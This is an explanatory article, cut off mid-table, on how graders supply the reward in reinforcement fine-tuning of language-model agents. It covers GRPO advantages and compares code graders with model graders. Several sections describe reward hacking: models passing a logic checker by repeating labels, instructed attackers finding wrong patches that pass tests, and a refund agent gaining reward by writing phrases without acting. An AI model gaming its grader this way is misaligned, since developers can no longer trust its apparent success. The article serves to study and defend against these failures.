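# Graders as the source of reward in reinforcement fine-tuning of language model agents

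## How a grader supplies the reward in reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model that has finished its general training and has it try each of a set of tasks several times. A grader gives every attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program, a second language model with written scoring instructions, or a web service that the developer runs. Training uses the grader's scores in place of the developer's own judgement, so errors in those scores affect what the model learns.

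Much of this training is now for agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps by calling tools (a search, a database query, a payment) and reading the results. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning for agents runs across about a million training environments, and that reinforcement learning on balance takes more computing power than pre-training. In this literature, the policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at one task, including any tool calls. Papers often call the grader a "judge" or "verifier."

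### Copying answers and scoring attempts

In supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler way to adapt a model, the developer collects tasks with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the fixed correct answers with a programmable grader that scores every candidate response, according to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted service.

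*DeepSeekMath* (DeepSeek, 2024) expresses supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning as one formula. For each token (a word or a piece of one) in a training text, the update changes the weights to make that token more probable, and a coefficient scales the change. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a dataset that people selected, and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the policy generates the text, and the coefficient depends on the reward. A negative coefficient makes the text less probable.

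Because the policy writes its own training texts, it can find solutions that nobody demonstrated. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding only correct final answers and a required layout. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But an update can only strengthen something the policy has already produced. OpenAI warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve this way.

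### One training step

A shop might want to train an agent to handle refunds. One of the training tasks is a message from a customer whose kettle arrived cracked. The customer bought it twenty days ago, and the shop's rules allow refunds for thirty days. The agent can look up orders, read the rules, issue a refund and write a reply.

The policy attempts this task eight times. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. In one, the policy refunds the full price; in another, it demands a photograph that the rules do not require; in a third, it refunds the wrong order. The grader gives each rollout 1 if the shop's records show the right refund on the right order, and 0 otherwise. Real training runs do this for many tasks at once. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, 512 in all, at each of 10,400 steps. For DeepSeekMath, it sampled 64 outputs per question.

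A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy task every rollout might earn it. The algorithm needs to know whether a rollout did better than the policy usually does on this task. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before 2024, answers that with a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The result of the comparison is the group-relative advantage:

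A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rewards in the group. Suppose the grader accepts one of the eight refund rollouts. The mean is 0.125 and the population standard deviation (dividing by eight) is about 0.33. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65, and each of the seven others gets about −0.38. If the grader accepts seven, each success gets about 0.38 and the single failure gets about −2.65.

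| Rollouts accepted, of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The step ends with the update. GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so if an accepted rollout began with a pointless search, GRPO credits the search as well as the refund. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability under the new weights by the probability under the weights that produced the token, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It also clips the ratio, which limits how much a single step can gain from changing the policy. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL)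 divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs.

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect, partly because of the division by the standard deviation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this division as a bias, because it enlarges advantages on questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. In the refund example, it multiplies the distance from the mean by about three when one rollout in eight succeeds, and by two when half do. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on the size of the group, the diversity of the rewards and which standard deviation the programmer chose. With the sample version, which divides by seven instead of eight, the advantage of a single success in eight falls from 2.65 to 2.47. One variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't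 divide by the standard deviation.

The division also removes information about how far apart the scores are, which matters for graders that give fractional scores. If a model grader gives seven rollouts 0.70 and the eighth 0.71, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to succeed.

When all eight scores are equal, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The grader's scores then contribute nothing to the update, whether the rollouts were all perfect, all hopeless, or the grader gave 0.6 to everything. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, note that such groups are common even with a correct grader, and that one method, DAPO, filters them out. The same arithmetic lies behind the advice in AWS's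 *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that a developer whose rewards are consistently 0% should begin with supervised fine-tuning, and that one whose rewards exceed 95% may not need reinforcement fine-tuning.

Customers of a hosted platform often cannot check whether these exact numbers apply to their own jobs. OpenAI mentions only "policy-gradient updates", a broad family that includes GRPO, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide for its Foundry platform, names no algorithm. AWS names GRPO for its Bedrock service, but its guide gives the group size only as "several responses per prompt". Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer writes the training loop and so picks the algorithm. The refund example therefore illustrates how comparison within a group works, but OpenAI's and Microsoft's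 services may work differently.

### How a grader can be wrong

A false positive is a bad rollout that the grader accepts. If the refund grader only searches the agent's reply for the words "refund issued", an agent can pass by writing those words without refunding anything. A false negative is a good rollout that the grader rejects. This happens if the grader requires a single payment in the records and the agent correctly splits the refund between a card and a gift voucher. Mathematics graders also produce false negatives when they compare strings and reject "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5".

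Both definitions depend on what the developer wanted. Gupta and Joshi observe that a developer who wants to reward sound reasoning has to count a right answer as a false positive when the steps behind it are wrong. Similarly, the shop must decide whether refunding the right amount is enough or whether the agent must also read the rules first.

The effect of a grading error depends on the other scores in the group. A single false positive among seven real failures gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight with pass-or-fail scores. The same false positive among six real successes and one failure gets 0.38. A single false negative among seven accepted rollouts gets −2.65, which pushes the policy strongly away from a successful rollout. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

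These errors create two risks that people often confuse when arguing about graders. Inconsistency means the same rollout, or an equivalent one, gets different scores across repeated calls, wordings or versions of the grader. Reward hacking, or exploitation, means the policy gets a higher score by using a flaw in the grader, without doing the task any better.

Gupta and Joshi call a grader's error random if it does not depend on the response once one knows whether the response was correct, and systematic if something in the response, such as a certain word or layout, triggers it. If a grader wrongly accepts one of eight equally poor refund rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 whichever kind of error it was. Random errors favour rollouts with different features from one task to the next, so over thousands of groups their effects mostly cancel. But if the grader accepts whichever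 rollout contains the sentence "your refund is on its way", it reinforces the same behaviour in every group, and the policy learns to write the sentence. In the studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, random errors mostly slowed learning, while false positives that the policy could trigger led to plateaus or collapse.

A perfectly consistent grader can still be easy to exploit. A program that searches for "refund issued" gives the same reply the same score every time, but the policy can earn that score by writing the phrase without issuing a refund. A grader whose scores vary randomly may offer the policy nothing to exploit. But if a model grader is inconsistent in a predictable way, such as by reliably scoring replies that open with an apology above equivalent replies that don't, the policy can increase its reward by opening with an apology.

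### From learned reward models to developers' own graders

Early graders for language models were reward models, networks trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The prediction serves as the reward. In an early case, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), OpenAI used human feedback to train models whose summaries beat those of models ten times larger that had only supervised training. InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, set the procedure that others followed: supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, then training a reward model, then using PPO to optimize the language model against that reward model.

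A prediction of human preference is only a proxy for it, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training leans on the proxy too hard. Human labels cost too much for an experiment of that size, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and from 90% of those labels they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they trained policies of the GPT-3 type against the proxies and watched the score from the large "gold" model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with the formula

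R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the trained one, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve has a single peak. If the formula held that far out, the whole gain would be gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Gao and colleagues also gave an argument about why the true score falls, which is relevant to the difference between the two risks. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true score still rises whenever the proxy does. A decline therefore requires more than this kind of noise, such as errors that optimisation can exploit.

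Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. A penalty on KL divergence helped no more than stopping the training early, though the authors thought this result might be sensitive to their settings.

Later work has mostly confirmed this picture and made it more precise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula holds for methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. Gao and colleagues had not found a clean law for the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as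 the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this law, collecting more data is a weak safeguard against overoptimization, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the attainable gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

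All of these experiments concern single replies and learned preferences. The formulas do not apply to a program that checks a refund, because it has no set of comparisons to enlarge. But the program is also a proxy for what the shop wants, so the underlying problem remains.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek graded mathematics, code and logic with fixed rules and test cases rather than learned reward models, because it had found such models open to reward hacking in large training runs. It saw no way to write similar rules for general helpfulness and harmlessness, so it used reward models for those. It limited them to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last training stage because it found that longer use could lead to hacking. The labels for the helpfulness model came from another language model. DeepSeek had that model compare each pair of answers four times, shuffled the order of the answers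 to counter position bias, averaged the verdicts and discarded the close calls.

A developer can also skip the reward model and prompt a general language model to score each rollout directly, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted). This needs no preference data, and it let ordinary customers define the reward themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reports that OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning as a research programme in December 2024 and later opened it to verified organisations for its o4-mini model. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. A string comparison grades the verdict, a second language model grades the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

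OpenAI has since begun to close the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft and AWS still offer reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft lists o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5 as models that customers can train, and AWS offers one of Amazon's own models and open models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family.

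### Three positions and what divides them

Microsoft's guide compares the main types of grader. Some developers prefer a code grader, a fixed program such as a string comparison or a set of tests, because it always gives the same rollout the same score and a policy cannot sway it with persuasive wording. DeepSeek chose this approach for reasoning tasks. Others prefer a model grader because a program can check the amount of a refund but not whether the reply was considerate or the explanation honest. AWS recommends AI judges for subjective work such as content moderation. Microsoft calls model graders "flexible but nondeterministic" and added three more models for use as graders in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). A third option is an endpoint grader, a web service run by the developer that the training platform calls for each score. Some favour it because the data needed for grading, such as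 the shop's order records, is on the developer's own servers. Microsoft offers endpoint graders only in private preview.

A combined grader uses a formula to merge several scores, as in OpenAI's security example, so developers don't have to choose just one. But the formula must give each score a weight, and the disagreement over which score to use becomes a disagreement over how to weight them.

Published experiments leave much of this unsettled. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, most tasks are mathematical, and none trains an agent in order to study errors in the grading of its work. Much of the argument about agents therefore relies on analogy. People who agree on all the arithmetic above still disagree about whether, after an agent has taken twenty steps, a grader should look at the final reply, the steps, or the state in which the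 agent left the records. They also disagree about how much inconsistent scoring a training run can tolerate, and about whether a better grader stops exploitation or only makes it harder to detect. Some also worry about how a policy that has learned to cheat its grader will behave when it is used where nobody grades its work.

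## The case for grading with code

Developers who grade with code mainly cite its reliability and low cost. In its April 2026 guidance, Microsoft told customers that deterministic graders, which always give the same output the same score, "should remain your default" because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible than model graders. With a deterministic grader, a rise in reward also reflects a change in the policy rather than a fluctuation in the grader. Microsoft recommends the simplest grader that works, such as an exact comparison for a number or a multiple-choice letter.

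DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks mainly because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking". *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process.

Both arguments compare code with models. They leave open how often code gives the wrong score, which researchers have since measured.

### String checks, similarity scores and Python functions

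The simplest code grader is a string check. OpenAI's *Graders*, the reference page for its platform, lists four operations: the output equals the reference, differs from it, contains it, or contains it regardless of capital letters. String checks give a score of 1 or 0 and suit answers with one acceptable form, such as a yes or the name of a city. The search for "refund issued" in the earlier example is a "contains" check.

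A text-similarity grader gives a fractional score for how closely the output resembles a reference text. Some measures compare characters, and others, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words or short runs of words. Suppose the reference is "The refund has been issued". The reply "The refund has not been issued" contains all five of those words plus one more, so it scores 0.91 on ROUGE-1, which balances the share of words matched in each direction. The reply "We sent your money back" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

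For anything more complicated, the developer writes a Python function called `grade`. The platform passes it two things: `sample`, which holds the policy's text and tool calls, and `item`, which is the row of training data for that task. The function returns a number. For the refund task, it might look like this:

```python
import json

def grade(sample, item):
    refunds = [json.loads(c["function"]["arguments"])
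               for c in sample["output_tools"]
               if c["function"]["name"] == "issue_refund"]
    expected = [{"order": item["order"], "cents": item["cents"]}]
    return 1.0 if refunds == expected else 0.0
```

The function collects every refund that the agent requested and returns 1 only if there was exactly one, for the right order and the right amount. An agent can't pass this check by writing something persuasive. But the function also rejects a refund that the agent correctly split in two, because it allows only one.

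The function runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft's guide gives the limits as 256 kB of code, two minutes of running time, 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space, with no network access. OpenAI sets the same limits. Without a network, the function cannot look up the shop's live order records, so it can read only what the agent requested and what the developer put in the data row.

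Errors in the function also affect the reward. If the function crashes or returns something other than a valid number, OpenAI gives the rollout a score of 0. A correct reply in an unexpected layout can therefore count as a failure because the grader could not parse it. Microsoft tells developers to handle all possible errors themselves and stops the whole training job if too many occur. A misspelled field name is harder to notice. Microsoft warns that if a field name in the grader doesn't match the one in the data, the job may fail silently or give wrong scores.

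### Adding scores and multiplying them

The formula in a combined grader can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, along with functions such as minimum, maximum and square root. In OpenAI's example, the policy extracts a name and an email address from a text. A similarity grader scores the name, so small misspellings lower the score only slightly, and a string check scores the email address. The formula is (name + email) / 2, so an output with the wrong address can still score up to 0.5.

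That may be acceptable for contact details, but it is a poor fit for refunds. Suppose one grader gives 1 if the refund is correct and 0 if it isn't, and another scores the reply's style between 0 and 1.

| Rollout | Correct | Style | (correct + style) / 2 | correct × style | correct × (1 + style) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, polite | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Right refund, curt | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
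| Wrong order, polite | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong order, curt | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the correctness and style scores gives 0.45 to a polite reply that refunds the wrong order. The right refund still scores higher, but GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same task. If all eight rollouts refund the wrong order and one is polite while the other seven are equally curt, the polite one gets an advantage of 2.65, as much as a lone correct refund would get under pass-or-fail grading. Giving style more weight can even put the wrong refund ahead of the right one. With 30% on correctness and 70% on style, the polite wrong refund scores 0.63 and the curt right one scores 0.44.

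Multiplying the scores eliminates the reward for wrong answers, but it also gives a correct refund with a style score of 0 the same reward as a failure. The formula in the last column avoids both problems by giving a wrong refund no reward and a correct one at least 0.5, with the rest depending on style.

The rule-based reward in *DeepSeek-R1* adds an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight, so a wrong answer in the required layout still earns some reward. This matters less once the policy has learned the layout, because a bonus that every rollout receives raises the mean by the same amount and drops out of the advantage. DeepSeek later added a third score, the proportion of the model's reasoning written in the target language. This score slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result more readable.

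### Partial credit

When every rollout fails, pass-or-fail grading produces no update, but partial credit can give some failures higher rewards than others. Suppose the shop's grader gives 0.25 for looking up the right order and 0.75 for the correct refund. If no rollout succeeds but three of the eight find the right order, those three get an advantage of about 1.29 and the other five about −0.77. The policy learns to find the order, which makes a full success more likely later. This is why OpenAI advises producing "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", and Microsoft warns that a model learns little from rewards that are too sparse or too uniform.

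The policy can also get partial scores without finishing the task. For example, an agent can look up the order and stop. Similarly, if a programming task rewards the share of tests passed, and six of ten tests for a sorting function use lists that are already sorted, a program that returns its input unchanged scores 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this problem worse because it can turn a small partial score into a large advantage. Microsoft nevertheless lists partial credit across several dimensions as a defence against reward hacking, along with explicitly requiring critical steps, such as a lookup before changing the records. The two defences are compatible if the formula makes the lookup a condition for the main reward, because a lookup alone then receives nothing.

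### Correct answers that checkers reject

For mathematics, the usual code grader extracts the final answer from a response and tests whether it is equivalent to the answer key. Its reliability has two parts, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts).

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of three widely used checkers on a reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, and these agreed closely with the verdicts of two people who labelled 1,000 answers. Precision was at least 0.99 on every dataset. Average recall ranged from 0.86 for the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, to 0.93 for the best. The simplest checker's recall fell to 0.78 on the hardest dataset. On general-science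 questions, where answers take more varied forms, the three checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

The rejected answers included 45° where the key had π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key had the equivalent binomial coefficient. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to harder problems with more complicated answers. This is a concern for grading with code because a checker may get worse as the policy improves.

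*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, based on 226,000 responses that another checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract applies it to all of the model's responses. The checker could therefore still accept most correct answers. Differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common causes of the wrong rejections.

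These rejections can remove the learning signal from the tasks that the policy is just starting to solve. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 hard problems, sampling eight rollouts per problem. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. For the 15% of problems where they differed, at least one rollout was right, but the checker gave all eight a reward of 0, so the policy learned nothing from them.

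Huang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when a rule-based checker rejects some correct answers during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the checker alone, then repeated the training with a small language model rechecking each rejected answer. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0% before training, 55.0% with the checker alone, and 57.3% with rechecking. So a checker that misses some correct answers can still train a much better model, though the model improves less than it could.

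Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked for the causes of wrong rejections without relying on any model's judgement. Xin rewrote 4,990 answer keys in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was certain to be an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of these, from the same software library, disagreed on about half of the rewrites. In that library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The checker often accepted an expression but rejected it when a full stop was added.

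One configuration returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and made no mistakes on the rest. On a platform that turns every crash into a 0, the missing verdicts would all be false negatives. The configuration also produced false positives that an average would not reveal. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more. If the shop compared five-digit order numbers this way, refunding order 10483 would count as refunding order 10482.

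The percentages show where the checkers fail, but they can't be used as error rates for a training run, because Xin did not train a model and real policies do not produce these rewrites equally often.

### Wrong programs that tests accept

For programming tasks, the grader usually runs the policy's code against a set of tests. Its typical error is to accept a program that is wrong in a way the tests don't cover. A wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so the error does not average out.

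Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how weak tests affect training. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained the same small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 250 exercises, once with rewards from the original tests and once with rewards from the extended set. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new exercises the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points. The number of wrong programs rewarded did not grow over the 400 steps, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded bugs the model would have written anyway. Two other small models gave similar results, but small models on short exercises are weak evidence about a capable agent that has more room to search for gaps in the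 tests.

Tests in real software projects leave more room for wrong patches to pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of tasks built from reported bugs in open-source Python projects, and a patch passes if the project's tests pass. In the current version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) reports that an attacker found a passing but wrong patch on 11 of 49 sampled tasks, or 22.4%. Gupta and Joshi cite the audit's earlier figure of 28.5%, which counted 14 tasks as exploitable. Rajan corrected that figure by comparing how each passing patch behaves with how the correct one behaves. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker's only passing patches were the real fix.

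Even the corrected figure of 22.4% depends on the attacker, which was Claude Sonnet 4. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches for 57.8% of the tasks on average. Both attackers saw part of the correct fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found them for 32.0%. Some of these patches may be legitimate alternatives. Counting only those that behave differently on a case the bug report describes lowers the 57.8% to 21.8%.

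These attackers had instructions to cheat. To see what ordinary training rewards, Rajan examined successful attempts that developers had collected to train coding agents. Among 873 attempts whose patches differed from the reference fix, language model reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests. One of these patches handled only the exact path that the test checked. A second model put the figure at up to 10.5%. The corresponding figure was 5.4% in a second dataset, and in a third it was 2.3% of a sample of successful attempts. All of these estimates are well below the rates for deliberate attacks.

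Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found this problem in at least 59.4% of them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader accepts too much or rejects too much depends on what it checks and who built it. The evidence supports them, since answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites make both kinds of error.

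### A logic checker that models exploited

Zhang's small models did not learn to exploit their tests, but models have learned to exploit other grading programs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be right, so the checker applies the proposed rule to the given trains and tests whether it produces the correct labels, rather than comparing the answer with a key.

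A model can pass this check by answering "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", which repeats the labels and contains no rule. GPT-5 Nano did this on 184 of 250 hard puzzles, while the larger GPT-5 did it on only one. Some answers put the list in the form of a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Models not trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers never used the shortcut, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

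They therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, changing only the checker. The second checker renamed the trains and cars before applying the answer. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names does not. With the original checker, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but it shows directly that training can teach a model to exploit a deterministic program. DeepSeek's reason for preferring rules therefore holds only for rules that test what the developer wants.

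### Whether developers can find and fix the errors

Supporters of code graders can answer that all these errors are stable, so a developer can inspect the grader's code and fix the mistake. Much of the evidence supports this. A few lines of code would fix most of the failures that Xin found in the default configuration, and renaming the trains closed the gap in the logic puzzles. Developers can also look for errors before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted the exercises on which wrong programs would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the grader, which means feeding it many odd or malformed outputs to see which it accepts.

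Some code graders prove reliable when inspected or attacked. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate checking program for each mathematical theorem. One author reviewed 177 of the policy's answers and the programs' verdicts, and traced no error to a faulty program. Rajan had an agent attack the graders of 61 scientific computing tasks for up to an hour each, and the agent beat none of them.

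But the repairs can be wrong as well. When Rajan asked a language model to write new tests that would block the bad patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also failed the correct patch. Using them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Running each new test on both the correct and the wrong patch solves this, and in later work Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training dataset. The method requires a correct solution and a wrong one that someone has already identified.

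Finding it is often the harder part. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for the setting it studies, that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the grader accepted, because the record shows the same verdict for them as for correct answers. The paper's remedy is to have someone independently check a sample of responses for correctness. How much such a check finds depends on who does it, as the jump from 22.4% to 57.8% with a stronger attacker shows. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks in the new version and found wrong patches that passed on 23.

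These repairs also do nothing for qualities that a program cannot check at all, such as whether a reply was considerate.

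## The case for grading with a language model

When eight rollouts all make the right refund, a code grader gives each a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour the considerate replies over the rude ones.

The same problem arises in a lot of valuable work. A lawyer can comment on a contract, or a doctor answer a patient's question, in too many good ways for an answer key to list. Normally, someone competent reads and judges the result. Supporters of model graders argue that a language model can do this for every rollout if the developer writes down what a good answer contains. AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge* tells customers that a language model can consider correctness, tone, safety and relevance together, whereas a substring match gives one coarse score. The model can also explain each score, which helps the developer see why a rollout failed.

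*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a code check as the simplest rubric, with one criterion and a weight of 1. On this view, model graders extend the method that works for mathematics to tasks with several criteria, some of which need judgement.

### One grader call, step by step

The developer begins by writing a prompt for the grader, often with a rubric in it. For the refund agent, the rubric might have four criteria:

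| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the amount refunded | 5 |
| Asks for nothing that the shop's rules do not require | 3 |
| Says when the money will arrive | 1 |
| Acknowledges that the kettle arrived cracked | 1 |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the policy writes "We have refunded $40 to your card." The reply states the amount and makes no demands, but it gives no date and doesn't mention the damage. Its reward is (5 + 3) / 10, or 0.8.

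The prompt also has placeholders, which OpenAI's platform fills in for each rollout. The placeholder `item.reference_answer` stands for the reference answer in the task's data row, and `sample.output_text` stands for the policy's reply. A grader that receives only the reply cannot check whether the agent issued the refund, so the developer has to add the tool calls (`sample.output_tools`) if the grade depends on them.

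The platform then sends the prompt to the grader with the developer's sampling settings. These include a random seed, a length limit and the temperature, which controls how randomly the grader chooses each word. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the developer can't change the temperature but can set how much effort the model spends. OpenAI offers nine grader models, the newest of which are o3 and o4-mini from April 2025.

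The grader has to reply in a fixed structure, with a list of reasoning steps and a number called `result`:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    {"description": "Amount refunded", "conclusion": "States $40: 5 points"},
    {"description": "Unneeded demands", "conclusion": "None: 3 points"},
    {"description": "Arrival date", "conclusion": "Missing: 0 points"},
    {"description": "Damage", "conclusion": "Not mentioned: 0 points"}
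  ],
  "result": 0.8
}
```

Finally, the platform clips the result to a range the developer sets. With a range of 0 to 1, a result of 1.4 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 0. OpenAI suggests that a prompt might ask for −1 when a reply breaks some condition, but this works as a penalty only if the range extends below zero.

As with a code grader, OpenAI gives the rollout 0 if the result is not a number, which can happen when the grader refuses to answer. AWS advises developers to return a neutral 0.5 when a call fails, which penalizes the rollout less if the group's average is near 0.5. But if the other seven rollouts all scored 0.9, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it is given 0 or 0.5. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a guide to a grading tool for agents, recommends dropping the whole group when a call fails. This wastes the other rollouts but avoids pushing the policy away from a rollout that may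 have been good.

### Scores, rubrics, references and rankings

Developers can ask a model grader for a score in several ways, and the choice affects the advantages. Suppose four rollouts all make the right refund. Reply A meets all four rubric criteria. Reply B is the short one above. Reply C is informative and sympathetic but demands a photograph, and reply D apologises for the damage without saying how much the customer will get or when. The rubric scores in this table follow from the formula, and the other model scores are invented for illustration.

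| Method | Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Code check of the refund | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 8, 8, 8, 7 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Score from 1 to 10 beside a reference answer | 9, 8, 6, 4 | 1.17, 0.65, −0.39, −1.43 |
| Weighted rubric | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.27, 0.35, −0.12, −1.50 |
| Strict ranking, evenly spaced | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

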